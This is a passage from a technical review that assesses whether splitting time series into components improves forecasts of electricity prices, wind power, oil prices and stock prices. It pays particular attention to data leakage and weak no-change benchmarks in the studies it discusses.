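| Nord Pool | Standard | 8.50 | 8.31 | 9.99 | 7 of 18 |
| Nord Pool | Weekday | 8.34 | 8.15 | 10.05 | 4 of 18 |

The best split reduced the error by 1% to 3%, while the worst increased it by 18% to 22%. Only a quarter of the splits reduced the error, and all of those used wavelets. The best split was chosen using the test results, so a forecaster choosing in advance would probably have reduced the error by less.

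The lightest smoothing gave the worst results. One likely reason is that a component with a time scale of about a day still drops at the weekend, so copying Sunday's values into Monday carries weekend prices over to a working day.

*Importance of the long-term seasonal component in day-ahead electricity price forecasting* (Weron, 2017) reports larger gains on the same data after also splitting the demand series the models use as an input. The regression's error fell by 0.35 to 0.80 percentage points. A neural network's error fell by 0.72 to 0.99 points, from a starting level of roughly 8% to 11%. Both the split and unsplit network forecasts were averages of five training runs, so averaging doesn't explain the network's improvement. But the figures seem to be for the smoothings that did best in the test period.

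### Averaging over many splits

A forecaster doesn't know in advance which degree of smoothing will work. *Importance of the long-term seasonal component in day-ahead electricity price forecasting revisited* (Jędrzejewski, Marcjasz and Weron, 2021) dealt with this by averaging over different degrees of smoothing. It tested the approach on three years of prices, up to December 2018, from Nord Pool and the Chicago area of PJM, a large American market.

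Each day, the researchers split only the latest 364 days of prices. The demand and wind forecasts extended one day further, which is not leakage because they were available before the auction. The researchers made 18 forecasts from each family of smoothers, using nine degrees of smoothing, each with two orders of data preparation. Two methods then used only errors from the two years before the test period. One chose the combination with the lowest error, and the other gave every possible combination a weight based on its error.

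For Nord Pool, the averaged forecasts had an MAE 14% to 16% lower and an RMSE 3% to 10% lower than the same model without a split. For PJM, the MAE was 0.1% to 7% lower with a small regression and 1% to 3% lower with LASSO, which selects the useful inputs from a large set, here 129. Averages based on the Hodrick–Prescott filter usually beat those based on wavelets. This is the reverse of the 2016 result, so neither smoother seems to be better in general.

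These comparisons give the split models an advantage, because their forecasts were averaged while the benchmark was a single forecast, and averaging usually reduces errors by itself. But for Nord Pool, most of the individual split forecasts also beat the benchmark, so averaging cannot explain the whole gain. For PJM, the individual gains were smaller and less consistent, so averaging may explain more of the improvement.

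### Forecasting the slow component

Copying the slow component works badly when prices change quickly. Chȩć, Uniejewski and Weron (2025), in *Extrapolating the long-term seasonal component of electricity prices for forecasting*, compared copying with a new method on German and Spanish prices from 2019 to 2023, a period that included the energy crisis. The new method forecasts the next day's 24 prices without splitting the series, adds them to the end, and then splits the extended series, as described in the previous section. Instead of discarding the added day after the split, it uses that day's slow component as its forecast of that component. Each forecast used only the preceding 1,456 days and information available at about 8 a.m. on the day before delivery.

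Every split forecast in the table is an average over ten degrees and types of smoothing. The figures are MAEs in euros per megawatt-hour, with the change from the unsplit model in brackets.

| Market | Model | No split | Split, slow component copied | Split, prices extended first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Small regression | 17.85 | 18.04 (+1.1%) | 16.87 (−5.5%) |
| Germany | LASSO | 14.76 | 15.72 (+6.5%) | 13.82 (−6.4%) |
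| Spain | Small regression | 12.06 | 11.56 (−4.1%) | 11.16 (−7.4%) |
| Spain | LASSO | 11.31 | 10.87 (−3.8%) | 10.17 (−10.1%) |

The split made the German forecasts worse with copying, but it improved all four with the extension, and RMSE also fell by 2% to 8%. Chęć and colleagues also tried extending the series with the previous day's prices, but the results were worse.

Their headline improvement of 3% to 15% in RMSE is relative to copying, not to forecasting the series without splitting it. They also calculate percentages from logarithms, so the 15% is an ordinary percentage reduction of 14%.

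Averaging may again explain part of the gain over the unsplit model, but not all of it, because the copied version also averaged ten forecasts and still failed in Germany. A fairer benchmark would average unsplit forecasts from training periods of different lengths, an established technique that Chȩć and colleagues compare to their own averaging. The new method also uses the unsplit forecast, so it is partly a combination of two forecasts of the same prices.

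They also calculated the profit from a small battery that buys in the hour with the lowest forecast price and sells in the hour with the highest. In Germany, the battery earned 88.8% of the profit possible with perfect foresight using the unsplit LASSO model and 89.0% using the new method, a difference of about €200 over five years. In Spain, the share rose more, from 79.4% to 82.9%. The gains are mostly small because the choice of trading hours depends only on how the forecast ranks them by price, while a better slow component mainly corrects the overall price level.

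### The same prices with and without future data

In *The impact of long-term seasonality on day-ahead electricity price forecasts*, an early presentation of their work, Nowotarski and Weron (2015) compared splitting the full series with splitting only the past data. They tested both methods on 30 weeks of forecasts, using the American prices and Nord Pool prices from 2012 and 2013. In the first, they split the whole series once and treated the future slow component as known, so the model had to forecast only the remainder. In the second, they predicted the slow component each day by copying its latest values.

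When the future component was known, the split forecasts beat the unsplit regression for most reasonable degrees of smoothing. When the component had to be predicted, the researchers concluded more cautiously that the forecasts were "not worse" than without a split. The results were better for Nord Pool, but the researchers called those for the American data unsatisfactory. They acknowledged that knowing the component in advance was an advantage, and presented the test with a known component as a step towards the real problem of predicting it.

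The past-only results can be compared by how much the split changed the error of the same type of model:

| Series and horizon | Measure | Change from splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Australian demand, half an hour | RMSE | −3% on average |
| Polish demand, 336 hours | RMSE | −4% |
| American and Nord Pool prices, next day (2016 results) | Weekly-scaled MAE | −3% to +22%, depending on the smoothing |
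| Nord Pool and PJM prices, next day | MAE | −0.1% to −16%, with averaging |
| German and Spanish prices, next day | MAE | −5% to −10%, with extension and averaging |

Leaked components had much larger effects in Jiang and colleagues' tests on weather and waves, cutting an LSTM's RMSE by 38% to 97%. Those series are different, so the figures don't measure how much leakage would help with electricity. But halving the error of a good electricity model just by splitting the series would be a far larger gain than the past-only results show.

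### Why electricity is a favourable case

The calendar fixes the main cycles in electricity demand at exactly 24 and 168 hours. A two-week input window contains 14 daily cycles and two weekly ones, enough to separate them. Because the cycle lengths don't change, a component is more likely to represent the same cycle from one window to the next than in a series with irregular cycles.

Having a lot of data helps too. Feng and colleagues had 30,216 hourly values for each region, so their network could learn from many examples of each cycle. They suggest that demand is more regular in Poland and New England, where it combines many more consumers, than in New South Wales. Simple linear models were more competitive in New South Wales, the smaller market.

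Electricity prices are less regular than demand, but the price level that reflects fuel costs usually lasts longer than a spike caused by one day's weather. Separating the two helps forecasters predict how far the price will fall after a spike.

However, models of the unsplit series also forecast regular cycles well, because lags of a day and a week capture much of the pattern. Splitting therefore helps most when the model lacks useful information from the history, such as a recent price level far from the average in its training data.

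## Wind speed and wind power

Wind lacks the regular calendar patterns that make electricity demand easy to split, yet wind studies report some of the largest gains from splitting. The largest gains, 40% to 60% lower errors, come from tests in which the components contained, or probably contained, data from after the forecast was made. In tests that split only past data, results range from a 7% lower RMSE to a 49% higher one.

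### Why forecasters split wind series

Temperature, humidity and rainfall usually follow regular patterns, but Bokde and colleagues note that such patterns are hard to find in wind. Wind speed changes over days as weather systems pass, over hours as the ground warms and cools, and over seconds and minutes because of turbulence. Forecasters split the series to try to separate these changes.

Small errors in forecast wind speed lead to larger errors in forecast power because the power in moving air grows with the cube of its speed. While a turbine runs below full output, wind that is 10% stronger than forecast produces about 33% more power. Some markets require producers to know their output up to 24 hours ahead, but most EMD-based studies forecast an hour ahead or less.

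At such short horizons the no-change forecast is hard to beat. Suppose wind speed has variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho^h$ between values $h$ steps apart, as in a first-order autoregression. The error variances of the no-change forecast and of the best forecast from past values are then

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho^h)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sigma^2(1-\rho^{2h})=\sigma^2(1-\rho^h)(1+\rho^h)$$

Dividing the second by the first and taking the square root gives the ratio of their RMSEs:

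$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho^h}{2}}$$

At the Gansu wind farm discussed below, the correlation between successive 15-minute values is about 0.97. With that correlation, the RMSE of the best forecast is less than 1% below that of the no-change forecast at 15 minutes, 3% below it at one hour, 14% at six hours and 27% at a day. The difference never exceeds 29%. It comes entirely from pulling the forecast towards the average, which doesn't require splitting the series. A gain over the no-change forecast that grows with the horizon is therefore not evidence that splitting helps.

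### Early hybrids and a second round of splitting

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Multi-step forecasting for wind speed using a modified EMD-based artificial neural network*, used daily and monthly average wind speeds from Zhangye in China. They split the series with EMD, dropped the fastest component, forecast each of the others with a simple neural network and added up the results. This did better than a version that kept the fastest component, which makes sense because a poor forecast of near-noise can be worse than forecasting zero. It also did better than the same kind of network on the unsplit series, but that improvement may be partly due to leakage, because they split the original series before forecasting.

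*A Comparative Study of Empirical Mode Decomposition-Based Short-Term Wind Speed Forecasting Methods* (Ren, Suganthan and Srikanth, 2015) compared EMD, EEMD, CEEMDAN and complementary EEMD (CEEMD) on 12 wind speed series. CEEMD adds each random noise series to one copy of the data and subtracts it from another, so the noise cancels when the copies are averaged. *Analysis of Empirical Mode Decomposition-based Load and Renewable Time Series Forecasting* (Safari, Price and Chung, 2020) checked this on a month of wind power data with 200 copies. EEMD left an error about 0.2% the size of the series, while CEEMD left only rounding error.

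Ren and colleagues compared EMD and its variants and found that they improved support vector regression significantly but a neural network only marginally. CEEMDAN with support vector regression performed best. Jiang and colleagues' tests showed that the ranking of the variants means little unless every split used only past data.

Later models split the data in two rounds. In *Wind power forecasting based on hybrid CEEMDAN-EWT deep learning method*, Karijadi, Chou and Dewabharata (2023) forecast wind power in France and Turkey at very short horizons, defined as a few seconds to four hours. They split the series with CEEMDAN, used an empirical wavelet transform to remove noise from the fastest component, and trained an LSTM on each component. The table shows the average RMSE for the French data over 12 months.

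| Method | RMSE | Change from the unsplit LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no split | 120.3 | – |
| EMD | 67.0 | −44% |
| EEMD | 62.9 | −48% |
| CEEMDAN | 64.3 | −47% |
| CEEMDAN, then wavelets | 47.1 | −61% |

The two-round model's RMSE was 55% to 67% below the LSTM's in every month. In *WindFusion-EW*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied the same two rounds to wind power data from France and Turkey. They split the series into components before dividing the data into training and test periods, so the test components contained information from later values. If Karijadi and colleagues worked in the same order, leakage would explain gains of this size.

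The 2026 paper's error figures are of little use. For six of its 14 models on the French data, the RMSE and MAE are identical, which can happen only if every forecast misses by the same amount.

### Three Chinese wind farms

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-step-ahead wind speed forecasting based on a hybrid decomposition method*, forecast wind speed up to an hour ahead at wind farms in Gansu, Liaoning and Jiangsu. They used one month of 15-minute measurements from each farm and tested on the last five days.

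Their method first computes a daily trend. It finds the midpoint between the highest and lowest wind speeds in every day-long window that contains a given moment, then averages these midpoints to get the trend at that moment. Some of the windows end almost 24 hours later. The method subtracts the trend and uses CEEMDAN to split the remainder. A separate temporal convolutional network, which computes weighted sums of past values at wider and wider spacings, forecasts each component from the last four hours.

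Li and colleagues kept test data out of the training components, but they tested on components from a split of the whole month. The table gives the RMSE in metres per second and its change relative to the same network without a split.

| Farm | 15 minutes, no split | 15 minutes, split | 1 hour, no split | 1 hour, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gansu | 0.77 | 0.40 (−48%) | 1.27 | 0.64 (−50%) |
| Liaoning | 0.37 | 0.20 (−47%) | 0.52 | 0.32 (−38%) |
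| Jiangsu | 0.44 | 0.22 (−49%) | 0.67 | 0.34 (−49%) |

At all three farms, the split model was more accurate an hour ahead than the unsplit model was 15 minutes ahead. Components that already reflect the next day's wind could easily produce this result, but it is hard to see how a better arrangement of past data could. In Gansu, the unsplit network was also no more accurate at 15 minutes than seasonal ARIMA, so it had extracted little from the past values beyond what a linear model could.

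### The same methods with past data only

Wang and Wu tested EMD hybrids on wind speed and solar irradiation and found that they could do worse than unsplit models. They proposed a simpler method. As Li and colleagues describe it, the forecaster removes the fastest component and forecasts the rest of the series with a single model. The fastest component changes as new data arrive, but it is such a small part of the series that the rest stays fairly stable. Wang and Wu report that this method beat both the existing EMD hybrids and the unsplit models.

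The method loses accuracy when wind behaves like a random walk, because a sudden change then tends to persist, and a forecaster who smooths it away starts from the wrong level.

Li and colleagues adapted this idea for a real-time test in Gansu, splitting only the data known at each moment. The unsplit network had an RMSE of 0.887 metres per second. CEEMDAN alone lowered it to 0.868 (2%), and adding the daily trend lowered it to 0.822 (7%). The 7% reduction is much smaller than the 48% in their main test, although the two tests used different months and the real-time model had a different design. The 7% also comes from only five days at one farm.

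Safari and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, with the same data and the same types of model throughout. They forecast the hourly output of a 20-megawatt wind farm in Saskatchewan one hour ahead. They had a year of data and tested on the last 20%. They split the series with CEEMD and fitted a separate model to each component. The figures are RMSEs, apparently in megawatts.

| Model | No split | Whole series split | Past data split |
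|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme learning machine | 2.25 | 0.88 (−61%) | 3.18 (+41%) |
| Support vector regression | 2.18 | 0.93 (−57%) | 3.24 (+49%) |

The method appears to remove more than half of the error when the split uses later data, but it adds almost half when the split uses only past data. The same experiment on Saskatchewan's hourly electricity demand ranked the three versions in the same order, and past-only splitting more than doubled the RMSE. So even strong daily cycles do not guarantee the small gains found in the Australian and Polish tests.

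The procedure put the past-only models at a disadvantage, though, because Safari and colleagues split the whole training period at once, so the models learned mainly from clean components. They updated the models after each test hour, but a few new values could barely change what the models had learned from thousands of clean ones. The experiment shows that this common design fails in real use, but models trained on past-only components might have done better.

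### Matching the remedy to the model

Chen and colleagues warn in their review that misleading accuracy would compromise the scheduling and control decisions that rely on the forecasts. If a grid operator held reserves of twice the forecast's RMSE for the Saskatchewan farm, it would set aside 1.8 megawatts based on the extreme learning machine's test with data leakage. With the forecasts available in practice, it would need to set aside 6.4 megawatts, almost a third of the farm's capacity.

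Chen and colleagues classify wind power models by design and by splitting technique, because the treatment of the boundary problem depends on both. Direct models forecast the series, while multi-component models forecast its components. The splitting techniques are EMD, VMD, wavelets, singular spectrum analysis and combinations of these. They sort remedies for the boundary problem into changes to the splitting algorithm, changes to how the forecaster draws training samples, and iterative methods.

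In a direct model, a remedy only has to keep later data out of the inputs. In a multi-component model, it also has to keep later data out of the training targets, as in the stepwise tests on water levels in Anhui.

A forecaster who splits the series with ordinary wavelets can replace them with one-sided ones. EMD has no fixed filter to replace, so a forecaster using it has to either extend the series before splitting it or train the model on components computed only from past data.

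### Longer horizons

The gains in the three-farm study barely shrink as the forecast horizon lengthens from 15 minutes to an hour, and in Gansu they grow slightly. A genuine gain should eventually fade, because all good forecasts approach the long-run average, but leaked components can stay useful for as long as they contain information about the period being forecast. The trend here uses data from almost a day ahead, so an hour is too short for the advantage to disappear.

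In *Multi-site Wind Energy Prediction System Based on Power Decomposition*, Xie, Tang and Zhang (2026) forecast output at six Chinese wind farms 6, 12 and 18 hours ahead. They used VMD to split the power series into fluctuations with periods longer than six hours and those with shorter periods. Three networks forecast each part, and a final model corrected the remaining errors. The inputs were the last 12 hours of power and recent measurements of wind, temperature, pressure and humidity.

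At six hours, the system's RMSE was 0.1065 on a scale where each farm's power runs from 0 to 1. The size of the gain depends on the benchmark:

| Benchmark | RMSE | How much lower the full system's RMSE was |
|---|---|---|
| The same system without VMD | 0.1189 | 10.4% |
| Plain LSTM | 0.1151 | 7.5% |
| Best rival network | 0.1080 | 1.4% |

Without VMD, the elaborate system did worse than a plain LSTM. The 10.4% may therefore partly reflect how badly a system built for two components works with only one series. The lead over the best rival was small but grew slightly, from 1.4% at six hours to 1.5% at 12 and 1.9% at 18. Xie and colleagues describe VMD as a preprocessing step and do not mention repeating the split at each forecast origin.

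The accuracy is hard to believe. The system explained 83% of the variance in power six hours ahead and 82% at 18 hours, without weather forecasts. In the autoregression above, the best forecast would explain 23% at six hours and 1% at 18. Real wind power may not follow that model, but the gap is very large. The plain LSTM also explained 81% at six hours, so VMD cannot be the only cause. Another possible cause is that the weather inputs included measurements from the forecast period. The paper's standard deviations are about 2% of the mean for every model and every measure, so they do not help in judging the results.

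The error tables in this study and in the French, Saskatchewan and three-farm comparisons omit the no-change forecast, so readers cannot tell how much even the unsplit models improved on it. On the wind series in Jiang and colleagues' leakage test, the plain LSTM did beat the no-change forecast, but adding past-only components made the LSTM less accurate.

### What weather forecasts add

A wind farm's own wind record may contain no sign of a storm front that will arrive in six hours. A numerical weather model can predict the front's arrival because it starts from conditions over a wide area and calculates how the atmosphere will change. Splitting only rearranges the farm's record, so it cannot supply this information.

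Bokde and colleagues write that weather models suit large areas and long horizons, while statistical and machine-learning models suit short horizons. Weather models take a lot of computing time, and not every market participant can get the data these models need.

A rough calculation shows when a weather model's forecast might become more accurate than one from past wind. If wind speed has a standard deviation of 3.3 metres per second, as in the Gansu data, and the same correlation of 0.97 between successive 15-minute values, the best forecast from past wind has an RMSE of 0.8 metres per second at 15 minutes, 1.5 at one hour and 2.9 at six hours. A weather model's forecast with an RMSE of 2.0 at all of these horizons would be more accurate after just under two hours. Even if splitting the series could cut the error of the forecast from past wind by 7% at every horizon, the weather model's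 forecast would still be more accurate after about two and a quarter hours.

A forecaster can also feed weather data into a model of past wind, but Wang and Wu point out that splitting the series loses its correlation with environmental factors, which makes them difficult to include in the component models. For example, air pressure may be related to total wind speed but only weakly to any one component. One solution is to split the weather variable in the same way, as Weron did with the demand forecasts in his electricity price models. Another is to give the components and the unsplit weather data to a single model.

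How much a weather variable helps also depends on the site. At one desert farm in the study by Xie and colleagues, air pressure accounted for half of the total importance of the inputs, as much as the farm's past power output. At the other five farms, air pressure accounted for less than 5%.

A forecaster can split a solar power series without any past data. The sun's position can be calculated for any future moment, so the forecaster can work out how much sunlight would arrive under a clear sky and forecast only the share that clouds will block. Satellite images and weather models can help with that share by showing approaching clouds before the site's own measurements register them.

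## Oil prices and exchange rates

Traders profit from any pattern they can find in oil prices, exchange rates and share prices, so the no-change forecast is hard to beat at short horizons. Some decomposition-ensemble studies nevertheless report errors 50% to 70% lower than those of the same kind of network applied to the unsplit series. The oil and stock studies below that report such gains included the test period in the data they split.

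### Why the latest price is hard to beat

Suppose everyone knew that a barrel of oil costing \$60 today would cost \$63 tomorrow. Traders would buy oil today, pushing today's price up to almost \$63. After that, only unforeseen news could move the price. This is the reasoning behind the efficient-market hypothesis, which in its weak form is that prices already reflect all the information in past prices.

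Expected price changes need not be zero. Shareholders expect a return for taking risk, but a return of 8% a year is only about 0.03% a day, and daily moves of 1% are common. Storing oil costs money, so traders may not act on a predictable price rise if it doesn't cover storage and interest. They also cannot use next month's oil to relieve a shortage today, so today's price can stay above the expected future price. These effects build up over months, so price changes can be easier to forecast over long horizons than short ones.

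If price changes are completely unpredictable, the price follows a random walk:

$$P_{T+h}=P_T+\varepsilon_{T+1}+\dots+\varepsilon_{T+h}$$

If each shock $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the no-change forecast has an error variance of $h\sigma^2$. Any other forecast from past data has the form $P_T+g$, where $g$ depends only on the past. Adding $g$ raises the mean squared error by $E[g^2]$, so a model whose components use only past data does best when $g$ is zero. If the no-change forecast has an RMSE of \$1.21 and a model's forecasts typically differ from the latest price by \$0.50, the model's RMSE is \$1.31.

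### Evidence from exchange rates

Economists have tested the no-change forecast on exchange rates since the early 1980s. In *Exchange rate models of the seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) compared this forecast, a random walk, with models based on economic theory and models based on past data, at horizons of one to twelve months. The random walk did as well as any of the estimated models. They restate this result in a companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*.

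They even gave the theory-based models the actual future values of inputs such as interest rates and money supplies, which a real forecaster would not have, and the models still failed to beat the random walk. Leakage in decomposition studies gives a model a much greater advantage, because it reveals future values of the series the model has to forecast.

Meese and Rogoff also support economist Michael Mussa's earlier observation that correlations between successive exchange-rate changes tend to be unstable over time. A correlation that a component model learns from the training period may therefore disappear in the test period.

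Later research has not overturned the result. Rossi (2013), in *Exchange Rate Predictability*, reviewed a decade of work, including studies that claimed to find better predictors or methods. According to a summary by the CFA Institute (2014), an association of investment professionals, she concluded that no model or method can consistently forecast exchange rates. Rossi found the clearest signs of predictability in linear models with few parameters, whereas a hybrid with a separate neural network for each component has many parameters.

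A decomposition model usually receives only past exchange rates, so it has less information than many of the models in these comparisons. In Toner and Darlow's linear tests, a split that used only past data improved exchange-rate forecasts 96 steps ahead but made them worse 720 steps ahead. Those results don't show whether the model, with or without the split, beat the no-change forecast, which is the benchmark that matters for a currency.

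### The founding oil study

In a 2008 study, Yu and colleagues applied the decomposition-ensemble method to the spot prices of West Texas Intermediate (WTI) and Brent, the main American and European benchmark crudes. They used EMD to split each price series into a few components, then trained a separate feed-forward neural network with one hidden layer to forecast each component.

An adaptive linear neural network then combined the component forecasts. This is the weighted sum with a constant described earlier, except that its weights are usually learned through small corrections. If $e_t$ is the latest forecast error and $\eta$ a small learning rate, the weight of component $k$ changes by $\eta\,e_t\,\hat c_{k,t}$. The weight of a component with a positive forecast therefore rises if the total forecast was too low and falls if it was too high.

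Yu and colleagues concluded that the results for both crude oils demonstrated the method's "attractiveness", and many later studies used the paper as a model. But they describe decomposing the price series before fitting the networks. Unless they repeat the decomposition at every forecast origin, this order lets information from later prices into the inputs.

### A daily oil model with less than half the error

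Hu (2021) followed the same three steps with newer tools, using 1,311 daily WTI prices from December 2014 to February 2020. CEEMDAN split the series, and an LSTM forecast each component from its latest six values. The LSTM had an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to the earlier days that seem most relevant. Hu tested the forecasts on the last 20% of the days.

For comparison, Hu also tested support vector regression and two methods that combine many decision trees, AdaBoost and random forests. Hu does not report the no-change forecast, but one can calculate its errors from the same public data, the US Energy Information Administration's *Cushing, OK WTI Spot Price FOB (Dollars per Barrel)*. The table gives the RMSE in dollars. The no-change figures cover the last 262 trading days of Hu's period.

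| Model | 1 day, no split | 1 day, split | 6 days, no split | 6 days, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-change forecast | 1.21 | – | 2.61 | – |
| LSTM with attention | 1.45 | 0.59 | 3.36 | 1.51 |
| Support vector regression | 2.14 | 1.88 | 3.50 | 2.38 |
| AdaBoost | 1.59 | 1.84 | 3.37 | 3.01 |
| Random forest | 1.57 | 1.43 | 3.56 | 2.51 |

Without a split, all four models did worse than the no-change forecast at both horizons. Splitting the series reduced the LSTM's one-day error by 59%, but the unsplit LSTM was 19% worse than repeating yesterday's price.

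But the split LSTM's error is also less than half that of the no-change forecast, and that gap cannot be due to a weak benchmark. To forecast this accurately, the model would have to explain about 76% of the variance in the next day's price change using only past prices.

The results at longer horizons are just as hard to believe. Four days ahead, the split LSTM had an RMSE of \$0.94, lower than the no-change forecast's \$1.21 one day ahead. If the price change on the fourth day is unpredictable, no four-day forecast can have a lower RMSE than a one-day no-change forecast for that day.

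Leakage is the likely explanation. Hu decomposed the whole price series, then fitted each model to the training part of a component and applied it to the test part, so the test inputs contained information about later prices. The other three models gained much less from the same components, and AdaBoost's one-day error rose. They may have been worse at using the leaked information.

### Adding news to the oil model

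Hu also used 23,033 Chinese news articles about oil to build a daily index of their mood. A program scored each article by counting positive words as 1 and negative words as −1, adjusting for words such as "very" and "not", and giving extra weight to words distinctive of that article. Each day's index was the average score of that day's articles.

Adding this index as an input reduced the split LSTM's one-day RMSE from \$0.59 to \$0.40. The paper reports this as a 46% improvement, but that figure is the difference divided by the new error. Relative to the original error, the reduction is 32%.

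News helped much less when the price series wasn't split. An index that gave no extra weight to distinctive words didn't lower the unsplit LSTM's RMSE at any horizon, and the weighted index gave the best RMSE at only three of the six horizons. One likely reason is that Hu also decomposed the whole news index with CEEMDAN, so its component values for one day partly reflected the next day's articles, many of which would report whether the price had just risen or fallen.

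The RMSE of \$0.40 is implausible because the test period includes Monday 16 September 2019, when the oil price jumped by \$8.34 after an attack on Saudi oil facilities two days earlier. Over 262 forecasts, that RMSE means a total squared error of about 42, so no single error can have exceeded \$6.50. The model must therefore have forecast a rise of at least \$1.84 for that Monday, even if its other 261 forecasts were perfect. Data up to Friday could not have included the attack, unless Friday's news index included weekend articles.

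### The right no-change forecast for monthly prices

Many oil studies use monthly prices, which are often averages of daily prices. The usual no-change forecast for next month's average is then this month's average. *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil* (2020), a Bank of Canada paper, shows that the last daily price is a better forecast if daily prices are unpredictable.

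Suppose daily prices follow a random walk whose changes have variance $\sigma^2$, and every month has $n$ trading days. The error variances when the forecaster uses this month's average and the last daily price are

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{2n^2+1}{3n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sigma^2\,\frac{(n+1)(2n+1)}{6n}$$

With 21 trading days in a month, the error variance is $14.0\,\sigma^2$ when the forecast is this month's average and $7.5\,\sigma^2$ when it is the last daily price. Using the last daily price lowers the error variance by 46% and the RMSE by 27%, because the monthly average is out of date by the end of the month. The Bank of Canada paper reports a theoretical gain of up to 45%.

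Averaging also creates a pattern that a model can learn. Successive changes in the monthly averages of a random walk have a correlation of about 0.25, because a price rise late in one month lifts that month's average only a little but lifts the next month's fully. A model that learns this pattern can reduce RMSE by about 3% relative to the usual no-change forecast, even though daily prices remain unpredictable.

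The new benchmark forecast actual inflation-adjusted oil prices more accurately than the usual one. Standard models also improved considerably when the researchers estimated them with end-of-month prices. But only forecasts based on oil futures (contracts that fix a price for later delivery) beat the new benchmark significantly, and only at horizons beyond six months. A small gain over the usual benchmark for monthly averages is therefore weak evidence that splitting the series helps.

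### Splitting oil prices with past data only

Xu and Wang (2023), in *Limited information limits accuracy*, tested whether EEMD still improves oil price forecasts when it splits only the prices available at the time of the forecast. They used monthly Brent and WTI spot prices and applied EEMD to a rolling window at each forecast origin.

They compared the usual decomposition-ensemble method with denoising, in which the forecaster uses the decomposition to remove what looks like noise and then forecasts the cleaned series.

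Both methods require new models at every forecast origin. To reduce the computing time, Xu and Wang used extreme learning machines and random vector functional link networks. These networks keep their initial random hidden weights, so training takes a single calculation instead of many rounds of adjustment.

EEMD did little to improve the forecasts, although most earlier studies had found that it helped. Xu and Wang conclude that those studies overstated accuracy by splitting the whole series in a single pass, and that their result is consistent with the weak form of the efficient-market hypothesis.

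However, the result doesn't prove that oil markets are efficient. If the models trained on a single split of each window, the boundary effect could make splitting look useless even for a predictable series.

Denoising was the exception. At long horizons, the rolling EEMD-denoising model had an advantage over the other models in the study. This is plausible if the price has a part that slowly returns to normal, such as the effect of a temporary supply shortage. Suppose this part has variance $v$ and a correlation of $\phi$ from one month to the next. A forecaster who could identify it would lower the error variance, compared with the no-change forecast, by

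$$2v(1-\phi^h)-v(1-\phi^{2h})=v(1-\phi^h)^2$$

With $\phi=0.95$, the gain is $0.0025\,v$ one month ahead but $0.21\,v$ twelve months ahead. A decomposition of past data alone can identify the temporary part only roughly, so the actual gain would be smaller. Removing noise could also help by making the model easier to estimate, even if the price has no lasting pattern.

### VMD in a moving window

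*MOECSO-Based Framework for Crude Oil Price Forecasting* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a test that uses only past data. It forecasts daily Brent prices one day ahead and, for each forecast, applies VMD only to a moving window of past prices.

The method doesn't forecast the components separately. Instead, it gives each component a weight and adds the weighted components into a single input series:

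$$x_t^{\text{rec}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,c_{k,t}\qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k=1$$

Each component's weight depends on how closely it follows the price and on the size and speed of its fluctuations. The method gives fast components less weight, so the input series is mainly a smoothed version of the price.

The weights add up to one, so the input series is also smaller than the original. A weight of 1 on every component would recover the original series, apart from what VMD leaves out. The models are refitted in every window, so they can learn to undo the change of scale, but they cannot fully recover the fast movements that the weights suppress. If the price is a random walk, this loss makes the forecast worse, because the latest movement is a permanent part of the price.

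Several different models then forecast the price from the input series. A search algorithm called MOECSO chooses how much weight each forecast gets in the final average, aiming for errors that are both small and steady in a recent validation period. This is an ensemble in the ordinary sense, and it has a useful guarantee. If model $m$ has weight $w_m$, the errors on any set of days satisfy

$$\text{MAE}_{\text{average}}\le\sum_m w_m\,\text{MAE}_m$$

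The average forecast's MAE therefore cannot exceed the weighted average of the models' MAEs. This limit doesn't apply to the sum of component forecasts, because their errors can accumulate.

The complete system had lower errors than statistical, machine-learning and deep-learning benchmarks, and the differences remained significant after a correction for testing many models. The study shows that a system that splits the series using only past data can do well on oil prices. But these comparisons don't separate the effect of VMD from that of averaging several forecasts. Running the same models and weighting procedure on the unsplit prices would show how much VMD contributes.

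Running VMD once over the whole window could also distort validation, because component values early in the validation period would depend on prices from later in that period. The search might then select models that rely on this information, which is unavailable on the day of the real forecast. That would make the final forecasts worse, so it cannot explain the reported gains.

### A stock-price model with 60% to 70% lower errors

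Lu and Zhang report some of the largest gains in finance. Their full hybrid combines the grouping and smoothing described earlier with a modified LSTM. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2022 and tested it on data from 2023. Its RMSE was 61% to 69% below that of a standard LSTM alone, and 9% to 24% below that of the best rival, which used the same components with a standard LSTM.

The modified LSTM multiplies the share of its memory that it keeps from one day to the next by $1/(1+\sigma_t)$, where $\sigma_t$ is its estimate of the market's current volatility. This is meant to make it forget faster in turbulent markets, but the factor only falls from 0.99 at 1% daily volatility to 0.97 at 3%, so volatility at those levels barely changes how much the network remembers.

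Most of the gain over the standard LSTM comes from the components, which were produced by splitting the full series and so contained information about later prices. Lu and Zhang calculated the data's scaling from the training period alone, which they describe as a way to prevent leakage, but this cannot remove that information from the components.

The benchmark was weak as well. Lu and Zhang don't report the no-change forecast, but their other figures allow a rough estimate of its error on the S&P 500. The LSTM's MAE and MAPE imply an average price of about 412 for this series, roughly a tenth of the index. The index rose 24% in 2023, or an average of 0.087% a day. That average was 0.108 times the standard deviation of daily returns, so the standard deviation was about 0.80%. At an average price of 412, the no-change forecast should therefore have had an RMSE of about 3.3.

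The LSTM's RMSE was 4.24, well above the estimate for a no-change forecast. Its high $R^2$ of 0.966 means little for a price series, because the no-change forecast would have had an $R^2$ of about 0.98. The full hybrid's RMSE of 1.34 is still about 60% below the no-change estimate, so the weak benchmark accounts for only a small part of the reported gain.

Lu and Zhang also simulated a strategy of buying when the forecast was above the latest closing price and otherwise holding cash, assuming no trading costs. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which they calculated as the average daily return divided by the standard deviation of daily returns.

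One can work out the ratio of a trader who always knows whether the price will rise. Suppose daily returns follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. This trader earns every positive return and avoids every negative one, which gives an average return of $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and an average squared return of $s^2/2$. The Sharpe ratio is then

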